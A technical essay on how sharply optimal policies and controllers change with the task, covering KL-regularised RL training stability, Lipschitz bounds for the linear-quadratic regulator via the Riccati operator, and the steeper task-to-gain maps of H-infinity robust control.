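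Real training adds sampling noise and shared parameters, and both can matter near ties. *R²PO* (2026) reports a case that resembles Xu's suggestion. The training reward required only that certain formatting tags appear, but the evaluation required exactly one of each, so outputs with redundant tags were tied with clean ones during training. The baseline model produced clean output at first, but redundant tags spread late in training, and the variance of its test reward spiked between steps 2,500 and 3,000. This drift among tied outputs seems real but small, since the baseline's error rate rose only to 0.875% in a separate perturbation experiment.

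Sensitivity during training also depends on the algorithm. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) perturbed three methods (PPO, SAC and TD3) as they trained a simulated running robot. A single spike in the learning rate made PPO collapse permanently, while SAC and TD3 stayed stable, although all three had earned similar rewards beforehand. Perturbing the reward scale gave similar algorithm-dependent patterns. SAC uses an entropy bonus and TD3 trains a deterministic policy, so regularisation alone doesn't explain which methods stayed stable. A constant that depends only on α and γ cannot account for differences between algorithms with the same optimum.

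Evidence is mixed on whether a KL penalty stabilises language models in practice. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained models on rewards computed from their own outputs, without correct answers. Combining two such rewards delayed the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 60 steps, but of the unsupervised methods, only the version with an added KL-based term stayed stable at both model sizes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, so a KL penalty merely opposes it and needs careful tuning. The two positions are compatible because the formula for π_β contains only the ratio r/β, so any fixed penalty is too weak for a large enough difference in reward.

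Rewards that depend on the model's own behaviour weaken the guarantee further. Suppose that moving the policy by one unit of total variation changes the reward by up to c, on top of an outside change of δ. The bound for whole responses then gives TV ≤ (δ + c·TV)/(2β), which rearranges to

TV ≤ δ/(2β − c), provided that 2β > c.

The policy depends on itself, as a fixed point does, and if the penalty is too weak relative to this feedback, the argument gives no bound. Games with very many players have the same structure because each player's reward depends on what the others do, and work on mean-field games also gives a threshold for the temperature.

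*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested a threshold of this general kind on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model answered each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so its answer probabilities could be computed exactly. It was rewarded for agreeing with its own sampled answers, and a separate bonus encouraged exploration. In runs that rewarded the majority answer and started from a broad spread of answers, every run collapsed with the bonus at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at 1.18 to 1.25 times.

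These runs used only two random seeds. The questions also shared parameters, and the model mostly settled on the same letter for all of them, so each run counts as a single observation. Unlike Xu's runs, though, these can be compared with a number that a theory of regularised training predicted in advance, and training on either side of that number gave different outcomes.

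## The linear-quadratic regulator: bounding the constant through the Riccati operator

In the linear-quadratic regulator, the controller changes gradually with the task because actions are continuous and each task has a single best gain, so there are no ties at which the controller could jump. Slutzky and colleagues derive one explicit bound on the Lipschitz constant that holds for all tasks. In one dimension, a short calculation gives the exact constant, which shows how loose their bound is and which of its conditions are needed for the Lipschitz property.

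### From the cost matrix to the gain

The state x is a vector that evolves as

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + noise.

The matrix A describes how the state develops by itself, and B describes the effect of the action u. Each step adds xᵀQx + uᵀRu to the total that the controller minimizes. Q weights deviations from the target state, which is zero, and R weights effort. Q specifies the task, while A, B and R stay fixed. Q must be positive semidefinite, so xᵀQx is never negative, and R must be positive definite, so uᵀRu is positive for every nonzero action. Slutzky and colleagues allow every such Q with a Frobenius norm of at most 1. Some limit on the size of Q is natural, because multiplying both Q and R by ten leaves the best controller unchanged.

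As a one-dimensional example, let x be how many degrees too warm a room is. Without heating or cooling, a fraction a of this deviation remains after an hour. The action u is the heat added, r is the price of energy, and the task q measures how much the occupants mind the deviation.

The controller minimises the expected total cost over an infinite future, without discounting. Noise with mean zero raises this cost but does not change the best controller, which is u = Kx for a fixed gain K. To find K, let xᵀPx be the lowest possible future cost from state x without noise. The matrix P is a fixed point of the Riccati operator,

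T_Q(P) = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

Here Q is the cost of the current state, AᵀPA is the future cost if the controller does nothing now, and the last term is the saving from the best action. The gain is

K(Q) = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

So the task-to-controller map first takes Q to P and then P to K.

### How the proof works

Write ‖M‖ for the largest factor by which a matrix M stretches a vector, and β for ‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖, which is large if actions are powerful or cheap. Slutzky and colleagues assume a stability margin, which simplifies to

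‖A‖ < 1/(1 + √2·(1 + β)).

This condition is demanding. Even if β is close to 0, ‖A‖ must be below 0.41, so every state has to shrink by more than 58% per step without any control. The upper limit on ‖A‖ falls to 0.26 at β = 1 and to 0.06 at β = 10.

The proof starts with a bounded set of matrices that must contain every solution P. If the controller never acts, a state of length 1 costs at most 1 + ‖A‖² + ‖A‖⁴ + ... = 1/(1 − ‖A‖²), since ‖Q‖ is at most 1. The best controller cannot do worse, so the set consists of all positive semidefinite P with ‖P‖ ≤ 1/(1 − ‖A‖²). The Riccati operator maps this set into itself. Its output is positive semidefinite, and because the last term only subtracts, the output has norm at most

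‖Q‖ + ‖A‖²‖P‖ ≤ 1 + ‖A‖²/(1 − ‖A‖²) = 1/(1 − ‖A‖²).

Next comes the contraction. Take two matrices P₁ and P₂ in the set and subtract T_Q(P₂) from T_Q(P₁). Q cancels. The term AᵀPA contributes at most ‖A‖² times the distance between P₁ and P₂. In the last term, P appears three times, twice outside the inverse and once inside it. Slutzky and colleagues change one occurrence at a time and add up the effects. Each outer occurrence contributes at most ‖A‖²·β/(1 − ‖A‖²), and the inner one at most ‖A‖²·β²/(1 − ‖A‖²)². The total is a perfect square:

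κ = ‖A‖²·(1 + β/(1 − ‖A‖²))².

The stability margin guarantees that κ is below ½. Because Q enters the operator as an added term, the fixed-point bound gives

‖P(Q₁) − P(Q₂)‖_F ≤ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖_F/(1 − κ) ≤ 2·‖Q₁ − Q₂‖_F.

It remains to go from P to the gain. P appears twice in the formula for K, and changing one occurrence at a time again shows that K moves by at most ‖A‖‖B‖‖R⁻¹‖·(1 + β/(1 − ‖A‖²)) times the change in P. Multiplying this factor by 2 and replacing 1/(1 − ‖A‖²) with the larger number 2 gives the result that Slutzky and colleagues state as Lemma 1:

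Lip(K) ≤ 2·‖A‖‖B‖‖R⁻¹‖·(1 + 2‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖).

### The exact constant in one dimension

With a single state and a single action, all the matrices are numbers. Take a and b to be positive. The Riccati operator and the gain simplify to

T_q(p) = q + a²rp/(r + b²p) and k = −abp/(r + b²p).

With the controller running, each step multiplies the state by the closed-loop factor c = a + bk = ar/(r + b²p). The open-loop factor is a.

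The slope of T_q in p is a²r²/(r + b²p)², which is exactly c². A small change dq in the task therefore moves the fixed point by dp = dq + c²·dp, so dp = dq/(1 − c²). The size of the gain changes with p at the rate bc²/(ar). Multiplying the two rates gives the local Lipschitz constant of the task-to-controller map at q:

|dk/dq| = (b/(ar)) · c²/(1 − c²).

This rate increases with c. A higher q makes the controller act more strongly and so lowers c, which means that the rate is highest at the lowest q. If a is below 1, the lowest task is q = 0, where the controller does nothing and c = a. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore

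Lip(k) = ab/(r(1 − a²)).

For a = 0.25 and b = r = 1, this is 0.267. Lemma 1 applies because 0.25 is just below the limit of 0.26. It gives 2 · 0.25 · 3 = 1.5, which overestimates the value by a factor of 5.6.

The global constant can also be much larger than the local constant for a typical task. If a = 0.9 and b = r = 1, the local constant is 4.74 at q = 0, 3.20 at q = 0.01, 1.11 at q = 0.1 and 0.33 at q = 0.5. If every occupant cares at least a little about the temperature, so that q is never below 0.1, the global constant falls from 4.74 to 1.11.

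### Where the slack enters

In the example with a = 0.25, more than half of the gap between 0.267 and 1.5 comes from rounding at the end of the proof. Before the rounding, the bound is 0.705. Replacing 1/(1 − κ) ≈ 1.36 with 2 raises it to 1.03, and replacing 1/(1 − a²) ≈ 1.07 with 2 raises it to 1.5. The second replacement is looser than necessary. The stability margin keeps ‖A‖ below 0.41, so 1/(1 − ‖A‖²) is always below 1.21, and using 1.21 instead of 2 would give a bound of 1.1 in this example.

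The rest of the gap arises because the proof adds the sizes of effects that partly cancel. When p rises, the future cost of doing nothing rises, but so does the reduction in cost from acting. In one dimension, the exact slope of the operator is a²(1 − s)², where s = b²p/(r + b²p) lies between 0 and 1. The proof replaces the minus sign with a plus sign and s with its upper bound β/(1 − a²). This gives a modulus of 0.27, although the operator never stretches distances by more than a² = 0.0625. Bounding the step from p to the gain loses a factor of about two in the same way.

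A general proof cannot just restore the minus sign, because the closed-loop matrix A + BK can have a larger or smaller norm than A, as Konstantinov, Petkov and Christov point out in *Perturbation Analysis of the Discrete Riccati Equation* (1993). Control always reduces the total cost, but with several state variables it may do so by letting one of them grow for a while.

In one dimension, the ratio of the bound in Lemma 1 to the true constant is 2(1 + 2β)(1 − a²). This ratio is at best about 1.7, and it is much larger when actions are powerful and lightly penalized, reaching about 42 at β = 10 and a = 0.05. The bound therefore shows that the constant is finite and roughly how it depends on A, but numerical computation is a better way to find its size for a particular system.

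### Failure at marginal stability

As a approaches 1, the exact constant ab/(r(1 − a²)) grows without limit. At a = 1 the room is perfectly insulated, so a deviation never fades by itself. With b = 1 and small q, the solution is p ≈ √(qr) and the gain is

k ≈ −√(q/r).

This is the square-root controller from the first section, so the task-to-controller map has no global Lipschitz constant.

The square root comes from a trade-off between using energy and letting the deviation last longer. If the controller removes a small fraction k of the deviation at each step, the deviation lasts for about 1/k steps, and its squares add up to about 1/(2k). The total cost is then q/(2k) for discomfort plus rk/2 for energy, which is lowest at k = √(q/r). With no control, any positive q would give an infinite cost.

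### Unstable systems

If a is above 1, deviations grow by themselves, so the cost of never acting is infinite and the proof of Lemma 1 fails at its first step. The task-to-controller map is still Lipschitz for tasks with q > 0.

An unstable system has to be controlled however small q is. As q falls towards 0, the controller spends the least energy that keeps the state from growing, and the closed-loop factor approaches 1/a. For positive q it is always below 1/a. Inserting c = 1/a into the formula for the local constant gives

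Lip(k) = b/(ra(a² − 1)).

The table compares stable and unstable systems for b = r = 1 and all tasks with q > 0.

| Open-loop factor a | Closed-loop factor as q → 0 | Exact Lipschitz constant | Bound from Lemma 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | does not apply |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.74 | does not apply |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | does not apply |
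| 1.1 | 0.91 | 4.33 | does not apply |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | does not apply |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.02 | does not apply |

A strongly unstable system has a smaller constant than a stable one with the same closed-loop factor. Most of the unstable system's gain keeps the state from growing, and this part is the same for every task.

A closed-loop factor close to 1 makes the constant large. The open-loop factor appears in the formula for stable systems only because the set of tasks includes q = 0, where the controller does nothing and the two factors are equal. The proof therefore requires open-loop stability, but the Lipschitz property can hold without it.

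If a is above 1, the gain that literally minimises the cost is discontinuous at q = 0. It is 0 there, because the cost penalises only control energy. For a = 2 and b = 1, however, the gain approaches −1.5 as q falls to 0. Konstantinov and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring detectability, which means that every part of the state that does not decay without control must affect the cost. They also require stabilisability, which means that some gain makes the closed loop stable.

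### Classical local analysis

Konstantinov and colleagues work with matrices and study small changes around one task. Write A_c = A + BK for the closed-loop matrix. If Q changes by a small amount ΔQ, then to first order the change in P satisfies ΔP − A_cᵀ·ΔP·A_c = ΔQ, so

ΔP = ΔQ + A_cᵀ·ΔQ·A_c + (A_c²)ᵀ·ΔQ·A_c² + ...

Each term is the extra cost at one step along the old closed-loop path. The controller's own adjustment does not appear, because it affects the total cost only to second order. Differentiating the formula for the gain then gives

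ΔK = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀ·ΔP·A_c.

The matrix A appears in these formulas only through A_c, so in any dimension the closed loop determines how sensitive P and K are to the task.

The operator that takes ΔP to ΔQ has eigenvalues 1 − λᵢλⱼ, where the λ's are the eigenvalues of A_c. As the largest |λᵢ| approaches 1, the sensitivity of P grows without bound, as it does in one dimension at a = 1. But the sensitivity can be high even when every eigenvalue of A_c is small. Suppose A_c has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, and the one-dimensional formula 1/(1 − c²) with c = 0.5 gives 1.33. The sensitivity of P, measured by the largest stretch factor, is actually 13.4, because this matrix amplifies some states before they die out.

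Konstantinov and colleagues test their estimates on a family of three-dimensional problems that become more sensitive as a parameter grows. They report overall condition numbers of 1.9, 6 and 51.5, which compare relative changes in P with relative changes in the data. One coordinate of each problem has an open-loop factor of 1, and its state cost falls from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01. For this coordinate, 1/(1 − c²) is 1.2, 5.5 and 50.5, so marginal stability appears to account for nearly all of the increase in the condition number.

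For very small changes in the data, the local estimate was at most about 2.5 times the actual change in these three problems. Local estimates are not guaranteed to hold for larger changes, so Konstantinov and colleagues also derive a bound for changes of finite size by constructing a contraction for ΔP around the known solution. In the most sensitive of the three problems, this bound was no longer available once P changed by about 0.05%.

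The classical results show that a global constant exists if all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size. Detectability and stabilisability then hold for every task, so the local constant is finite everywhere and varies continuously with Q. The set of tasks is closed and bounded, so the local constant has a maximum on it, and because the set is also convex, this maximum is the global constant. The same argument works for an unstable but stabilisable system if xᵀQx is at least some fixed positive multiple of |x|² for every task. Lemma 1 adds an explicit number computable from A, B and R without solving a Riccati equation, but only for systems within the stability margin.

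Later work made the local bounds easier to use and extended them. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, bound the change in P when A, B and Q all change by at most ε. Their bound is proportional to ε·τ²/(1 − ρ²), where ρ < 1 is a rate at which closed-loop states eventually shrink and τ measures how much they may grow first. The bound requires ε to be small, but A need not be stable. They also show that no single constant works for all systems. The system with a = 1 and b = ε is within ε of the one with a = 1 and b = 0, which no controller can stabilise and for which P does not exist. *Sensitivity analysis of the discrete-time algebraic Riccati equation* generalises the bounds of Konstantinov and colleagues to action costs R that are not positive definite. Such an R may have no inverse, in which case the bound in Lemma 1 is undefined.

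### Contraction in other distances

If a is above 1, the Riccati operator is not a contraction in the ordinary distance between numbers. For a = 2, its slope at p = 0 is 4, so it moves small values of p farther apart. It does contract if distance is measured by ratios instead of differences.

Philippe Bougerol proved a general result of this kind in 1993. As Gaubert and Qu (2012) recount in *The contraction rate in Thompson metric of order-preserving flows on a cone*, he showed that the Riccati operator never increases the invariant Riemannian distance between positive definite matrices. Changing the units or coordinates of the state does not change this distance. For positive numbers, it is |log p − log p′|. The operator is a strict contraction if the system is controllable (actions can steer the state anywhere) and observable (every nonzero state eventually incurs a cost). For a = 2 and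 b = r = q = 1, the modulus in this distance is 0.38.

Liverani and Wojtkowski proved similar results for the Thompson distance. The Thompson distance between two positive definite matrices P and P′ is log λ, where λ is the smallest number such that xᵀPx ≤ λ·xᵀP′x and xᵀP′x ≤ λ·xᵀPx for every x. The tasks 0.0001 and 0.0004 are log 4 ≈ 1.39 apart, as are the tasks 0.1 and 0.4.

In the Thompson distance, the map from Q to P has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the proof needs no contraction argument. Suppose Q′ is at most λ times Q, with λ ≥ 1. When the optimal controller for Q is used under Q′, its state costs rise by at most a factor of λ and its action costs stay the same, so its total cost is at most λ times as high. The optimal controller for Q′ costs no more than that, so P(Q′) is at most λ·P(Q). Exchanging Q and Q′ completes the proof.

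This holds for every stabilisable system, including the marginal case a = 1. In one dimension, doubling q also never more than doubles the gain k. At a = 1 and r = 1, increasing q from 0.0001 to 0.0004 roughly doubles the gain, from 0.01 to 0.02. The Lipschitz constant at marginal stability is therefore infinite because tasks are compared by their differences. If they are compared by their ratios, the constant is finite, but the task q = 0 is then infinitely far from every other task.

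The fixed-point bound would not show this, because the modulus of the Riccati operator in the ratio distance approaches 1 for every a as q approaches 0. At a = 2, b = r = 1 and q = 0.0001, the modulus is 0.99, which gives a bound of 100 where the true constant is at most 1.

Gaubert and Qu study noise whose size depends on the state and the action. Under suitable conditions, the flow of the resulting continuous-time Riccati equation still contracts the Thompson distance, but at a uniform rate only on sets of matrices with a common upper bound. The flow can increase the invariant Riemannian distance, so Bougerol's result does not carry over. The cost comparison above requires no assumption about the noise and holds whenever the optimal costs are finite.

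### What a slightly wrong gain costs

Suppose the task changes but the controller keeps its old gain. The loss is smaller than the error in the gain suggests, because the cost is flat around its minimum. Mania and colleagues use an exact formula from earlier work by Fazel and colleagues. If J(K) is the average cost per step under constant noise and K* is the optimal gain, with P* its cost matrix, then

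J(K) − J(K*) = tr(Σ(K)·(K − K*)ᵀ(R + BᵀP*B)(K − K*)),

for every gain K that keeps the system stable. Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and Σ(K) is the long-run covariance of the state, which records how far the noise spreads it. The error K − K* appears twice, so halving it cuts the loss to about a quarter.

In a room with a = 0.9, b = r = 1, noise of variance 1 and a true task of q = 0.5, the best gain is −0.421 and the average cost is 0.8789. A controller tuned for q = 0.4 has a gain of −0.385, which is 9% too weak, but its cost is only 0.39% higher. Tuning for q = 0.49 makes the error in the task ten times smaller and the extra cost more than a hundred times smaller, at 0.003%.

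If two tasks are δ apart, their gains differ by at most Lδ, where L is the Lipschitz constant, so this loss is at most proportional to L²δ². In the discounted problems of the previous section, the bound on lost reward was only proportional to the change in reward, because the policy can switch abruptly at a tie.

The factor Σ(K) matters if the old gain barely stabilises the system. At a = 1, the optimal gain for q = 0 is 0. If the controller keeps this gain when q = 0.0001, noise accumulates without limit and the average cost is infinite, although the correct gain is only 0.01 away. This can happen only if the old gain never stabilised the system, because the task does not affect the dynamics and a gain that is stabilising under one task is stabilising under all of them.

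A learned gain has no such guarantee. Suppose a = 2 and b = r = 1, with q close to 0. The best gain is close to −1.5, and the closed loop is stable only for gains between −3 and −1. If a network's gain is too weak by 0.5 or more, the cost is infinite. The Lipschitz constant for this system is only 0.17, so a map that varies little with the task may still need to be learned accurately.

Mania and colleagues prove a parallel result for errors in the model of the dynamics. A designer estimates A and B with an error of at most ε and then computes the gain as if the estimates were exact. The proof uses the same steps as above. The error in P is proportional to ε, so the error in K is too, and the cost exceeds the optimum by at most a multiple of ε². An earlier method, which guards explicitly against model error, has a bound on excess cost proportional to ε, but it tolerates larger errors. Here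 even an exactly computed gain may fail to stabilise the true system, because it is optimal for the estimated dynamics. The ε² guarantee therefore holds only if ε is small enough for that gain to stabilise the true system.

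## Robust control: when a safety requirement makes the map steeper

The ordinary regulator is designed without regard to disturbances, because zero-mean random noise does not change the best gain. H-infinity control is designed for the worst disturbance. Slutzky and colleagues use it as a simple model of safety and prove that it can make the map from cost matrix to gain steeper. In one dimension we can calculate the increase in steepness exactly, and it depends on how strict the requirement is and which robust controller we choose.

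### A game against the disturbance

Suppose that a disturbance w pushes the state at every step:

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + D·w_t.

The matrix D determines which parts of the state the disturbance can reach. In a heated room, w could be a draught from a window. The state starts at zero, and an adversary who knows the controller picks the whole sequence of disturbances. H-infinity control minimises the worst ratio of cost to disturbance energy,

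sup over w of Σ(xᵀQx + uᵀRu) / Σ|w|².

*Competitive Control* (2021) describes this ratio as the worst-case gain from the energy in the disturbance to the controller's cost. For a linear controller, the ratio does not depend on the size of the disturbance, because doubling the disturbance quadruples both the cost and the energy.

A controller achieves level η if the ratio never exceeds η². A lower level is a stronger guarantee. However, *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching and H∞ Constraint* (2026) points out that a suitable controller may not exist if the level is too low.

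To find a controller for a given level, engineers replace the ratio with a game. The controller minimises, and the adversary maximises,

Σ(xᵀQx + uᵀRu − η²|w|²).

Each unit of energy the adversary uses now reduces the total by η². If the controller achieves level η, no disturbance can make the total positive. Otherwise, some disturbance can, and the adversary can make the total arbitrarily large by scaling that disturbance up.

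As in the ordinary problem, a matrix P describes the value of the game from each state. It solves a Riccati equation with one extra term, which we can write as

P = Q + AᵀP(I + (BR⁻¹Bᵀ − η⁻²DDᵀ)P)⁻¹A.

Here BR⁻¹Bᵀ represents the controller's influence on the state and η⁻²DDᵀ the adversary's. As η grows, the adversary's term goes to zero, leaving the ordinary Riccati equation. The matrix η²I − DᵀPD must also be positive definite, or the adversary could increase the objective without limit in a single step. The best action is again a fixed gain times the state, and the worst disturbance has the same form. *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) gives an explicit formula for that disturbance.

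### Choosing one robust gain per task

A task usually has many robust controllers. *H-infinity control problem for general discrete-time systems* (2014) uses a free parameter to describe all controllers that achieve a given level. Setting this parameter to zero gives the "central" controller.

Slutzky and colleagues select one controller by finding the lowest achievable level η for each cost matrix Q and taking the gain from the game Riccati equation at that level. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) calls the resulting policy the H-infinity minimax controller. The task therefore affects the gain through both Q and η. The Lipschitz constant depends on both the choice of the lowest level and the choice of the gain from this equation.

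### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Write K_safe for this robust map and K_unsafe for the ordinary regulator's map. The tasks are the same as in Lemma 1. Theorem 1 of Slutzky and colleagues gives the bound

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α_align³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(K_unsafe).

The coefficient grows without limit as ‖A‖ approaches 0, but when it is below 1, the theorem does not show that the robust map is steeper. Even with α_align at its maximum of 1 and ‖B‖ = ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1, the coefficient exceeds 1 only when ‖A‖ is below 1/6.

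The theorem has three assumptions. One is the stability margin from Lemma 1, which requires every state to shrink quickly without control.

Another is that A, B and D are symmetric and commute with one another and with R. The system then splits into independent one-dimensional systems along perpendicular directions. Few real systems split this way, but a building would if no heat passed between its rooms and each room had its own heater and draught.

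The remaining assumption concerns the alignment factor α_align, a number between 0 and 1. It is 1 if a single direction decays most slowly, responds most strongly to actions and has the lowest action cost. Otherwise, we ask of each direction how close it comes to all three extremes at once. A direction with open-loop factor a, action strength b and action cost r qualifies for a value α if

1 − |a| ≤ (1 − ‖A‖)/α, |b| ≥ α‖B‖ and r ≤ 1/(α‖R⁻¹‖).

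The alignment factor is the largest α for which some direction qualifies. Suppose one room has a = 0.25 and b = 0.5, another has a = 0.1 and b = 1, and r is 1 in both. The first room qualifies only up to α = 0.5, because its heater is half as strong as the second room's. The second qualifies up to 0.75/0.9 ≈ 0.83, so α_align is 0.83. Its cube, 0.58, appears in the theorem because each of the three conditions can introduce a factor of α.

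The theorem also requires that a direction attaining this value has a nonzero a and that the disturbance reaches that direction. If either condition fails, there would be no reason for the robust controller to act in that direction.

### How the proof reduces the problem to one dimension

Slutzky and colleagues restrict Q to matrices that split along the same directions as the system. Iterating the game Riccati equation from P = 0 then never mixes the directions, so the robust gain splits too. The tasks with such a Q are a subset of all the tasks, so the largest slope over them is a lower bound on the largest slope over all tasks.

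If every direction has its own gain, the adversary does best by putting all the energy into the direction with the highest worst-case ratio, so the ratio for the whole system is the largest of the one-dimensional ratios. The direction with the largest optimal ratio, called the active direction, sets the lowest achievable ratio for the system. To achieve it, the gain in the active direction must equal the one-dimensional optimum, but the gains in the other directions can differ somewhat from their own optima without raising this ratio.

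The proof then picks a task with a substantial cost in the well-aligned direction and tiny costs elsewhere. That direction is active for this task and all nearby tasks, so its gain follows the one-dimensional formula. The slope of that formula is a lower bound on Lip(K_safe). Dividing this bound by the upper bound on Lip(K_unsafe) from Lemma 1, and dropping a factor of 1/(1 − ‖A‖), gives the coefficient.

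### The exact constants in one dimension

Let a be between 0 and 1, and let b, r and d be positive. With a gain k, each step multiplies the state by c = a + bk. If c is positive, the worst disturbance is a steady push, which eventually holds the state at d·w/(1 − c). If c is negative, the worst disturbance changes sign at every step. In both cases the ratio is

d²(q + rk²)/(1 − |a + bk|)².

Only the numerator and denominator matter for the best gain, since d² is a constant factor. Write k = −m with m ≥ 0. As long as bm is at most a, the denominator is (1 − a + bm)², and the derivative of the ratio has the same sign as r(1 − a)m − bq. The minimum is at m = bq/(r(1 − a)), so

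k = −qb/(r(1 − a)), for q up to ra(1 − a)/b².

At the upper end of this range, k is −a/b and the controller removes the whole deviation in one step. A stronger gain would overshoot, use more energy and make |c| larger again, so the gain stays at −a/b for every higher q. Slutzky and colleagues derive the same formula for the lower range, and solving the game Riccati equation at the lowest level confirms the result in both ranges.

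The robust map's Lipschitz constant is its slope in the lower range, b/(r(1 − a)). This is (1 + a)/a times as large as the ordinary regulator's constant, ab/(r(1 − a²)). The table shows both constants for b = r = 1.

| Open-loop factor a | Ordinary constant | Robust constant | Exact ratio | Coefficient in Theorem 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 11 | 1.67 |
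| 0.25 | 0.267 | 1.333 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 | does not apply |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 10 | 2.1 | does not apply |

At a = 0.25, the robust map is five times as steep as the ordinary map, but the coefficient of 0.67 is too small to show that it is steeper at all. Most of this gap arises because Lemma 1 overestimates the ordinary constant by a factor of 5.6. The term that the proof drops accounts for the remaining factor of 1.33. The lower bound on the robust constant is exact here.

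The exact ratio is above 2 for every stable system and does not depend on b or r. It grows without limit as a decreases, but only because the ordinary constant approaches 0. The robust constant also decreases, towards b/r.

The reason is that random shocks and steady pushes accumulate differently. With d = 1 and random noise of variance 1, the average cost per step is (q + rk²)/(1 − c²), which the ordinary gain minimises. If a is small, most of each random shock has disappeared before the controller can respond, so acting achieves little. A steady push keeps acting in the same direction, so the controller can counteract it even if a is small.

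### What the steepest slope leaves out

The ratio of the two maps' steepness can be large even when both controllers have gains close to zero. At a = 0.01, the robust map is 101 times as steep as the ordinary one, but its gain never exceeds 0.01 in size. Using a gain of zero for every task would therefore give an error of at most 0.01 in the gain.

Even at a = 0.25, the robust map is steep only for q below 0.1875. If q ranges from 0 to 1, the robust gain is constant over the other 81% of tasks, where the ordinary gain still changes. Over the whole range, the robust gain moves from 0 to −0.25 and the ordinary gain from 0 to −0.127. The robust gain moves about twice as far, but its steepest slope is five times as large. A learner that samples q evenly over this range would have to fit the gain accurately below 0.1875 but could use a single gain for the remaining tasks.

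### How the level affects the constant

The factor of five also depends on requiring the lowest possible level for each task separately. An engineer might instead fix one level for all tasks. The next table gives the Lipschitz constant for a fixed level, calculated from the game Riccati equation with a = 0.25, b = r = d = 1 and tasks with q between 0 and 0.1.

| Requirement on the ratio of cost to energy | Lipschitz constant |
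| --- | --- |
| none (ordinary regulator) | 0.27 |
| at most 1 | 0.27 |
| at most 0.2 | 1.05 |
| at most 0.16 | 3.45 |
| at most 0.151, the lowest possible for q = 0.1 | infinite |
| the lowest possible for each task separately | 1.33 |

A strict safety requirement can make the map infinitely steep, while a lenient one doesn't make it any steeper. The fixed-point bound explains why. The gain changes with q at the rate (b/(ra))·σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the slope of the game Riccati operator at its fixed point. Lowering the level strengthens the adversary and raises σ. For a task with q below 0.1875, σ equals 1 at the lowest possible level, so the operator no longer contracts near its fixed point and the rate is infinite.

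The last row is still finite because the level changes with the task. A higher q raises the lowest achievable level, which relaxes the requirement and offsets most of the extra sensitivity.

### Ties between directions

This offset can fail when there are two directions, because they share one level. Suppose two separate rooms each have a = 0.25 and b = r = d = 1. The first room's task is q₁ = 0.1, and the second room's task, q₂, rises towards 0.1 from below. The first room is active, so it sets the limit on the ratio at 0.151. The fixed requirement in the table's second-to-last row then applies to the second room.

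Its gain is −0.067 at q₂ = 0.09, −0.109 at 0.099, −0.125 at 0.0999 and −0.133 at 0.1. On average, the gain changes by 6.7 per unit of q₂ between 0.09 and 0.1, by 25 between 0.099 and 0.1, and by 82 between 0.0999 and 0.1. The map is continuous, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The same happens in any system that satisfies the commutativity assumption and has at least two directions with nonzero a, b and d, because we can always choose small costs that make two directions tie in this way. Theorem 1 still holds in these cases, but its left-hand side is infinite.

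The selection rule causes this infinite slope, and robustness does not require it. The second room could use its own one-dimensional optimum, −q₂/0.75, whatever happens in the first room. Slutzky and colleagues prove that combining the one-dimensional optima achieves the same lowest level for the whole system. On tasks that split along the same directions, the combined map has a Lipschitz constant of 1.33 in this example. Equally robust teachers can therefore differ greatly in how steeply they depend on the task, and a designer could choose the smoother one.

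### Numerical estimates of the ratio

Slutzky and colleagues also estimate the ratio Lip(K_safe)/Lip(K_unsafe) numerically, mostly for systems with four state variables. For each random system, they generate 4,800 cost matrices and compute both gains for each matrix. They then take the largest ratio of change in gain to change in Q over all pairs. They compute the robust gain by searching for the lowest feasible level, and leave out tasks for which the search finds no solution.

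One set of systems is meant to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. It has ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α_align = 0.9, while ‖A‖ takes eight values from 0.05 to 0.4. The theorem's coefficient is then 0.243/‖A‖, which falls from 4.9 to 0.6 as ‖A‖ rises and exceeds 1 only for the four smallest values of ‖A‖. The estimated ratio also falls as ‖A‖ rises, but it stays above 1 for all eight values. The largest ‖A‖, 0.4, is outside the stability margin, whose limit for these systems is 0.361.

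The other set contains 90 systems with random matrices that do not commute. ‖A‖ is 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, and the two larger values also violate the stability margin. The estimated ratio again stays above 1, including for systems with eight state variables and 19,200 cost matrices each. This is evidence that the theorem's restrictive assumptions are not what makes the robust map steeper.

The size of the estimates is harder to interpret. Apart from numerical error, the largest slope in a sample cannot exceed the true constant. The constants for both maps may therefore be underestimated, so the estimated ratio could be too high or too low. For the systems that satisfy the assumptions, the true ratio is infinite if at least two directions have nonzero a, b and d, as random systems almost always do. Any finite estimate then depends on how close the sampled tasks are to a tie and to each other. Symmetric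 four-by-four matrices form a ten-dimensional space, where 4,800 random points are mostly far apart. The estimates therefore reflect moderately large changes of task more than the steepest slope, which may make them more relevant to learning from examples.

The robust gain is also very sensitive to numerical error in the level η. For a = 0.25, b = r = d = 1 and q = 0.1, using a level 1% above the lowest weakens the gain from −0.133 to −0.099. Slutzky and colleagues describe their search but do not say how precisely it locates the lowest level. A search that stops slightly too high would smooth out the steepest parts of the map, and errors that vary between tasks would add spurious differences between their gains.

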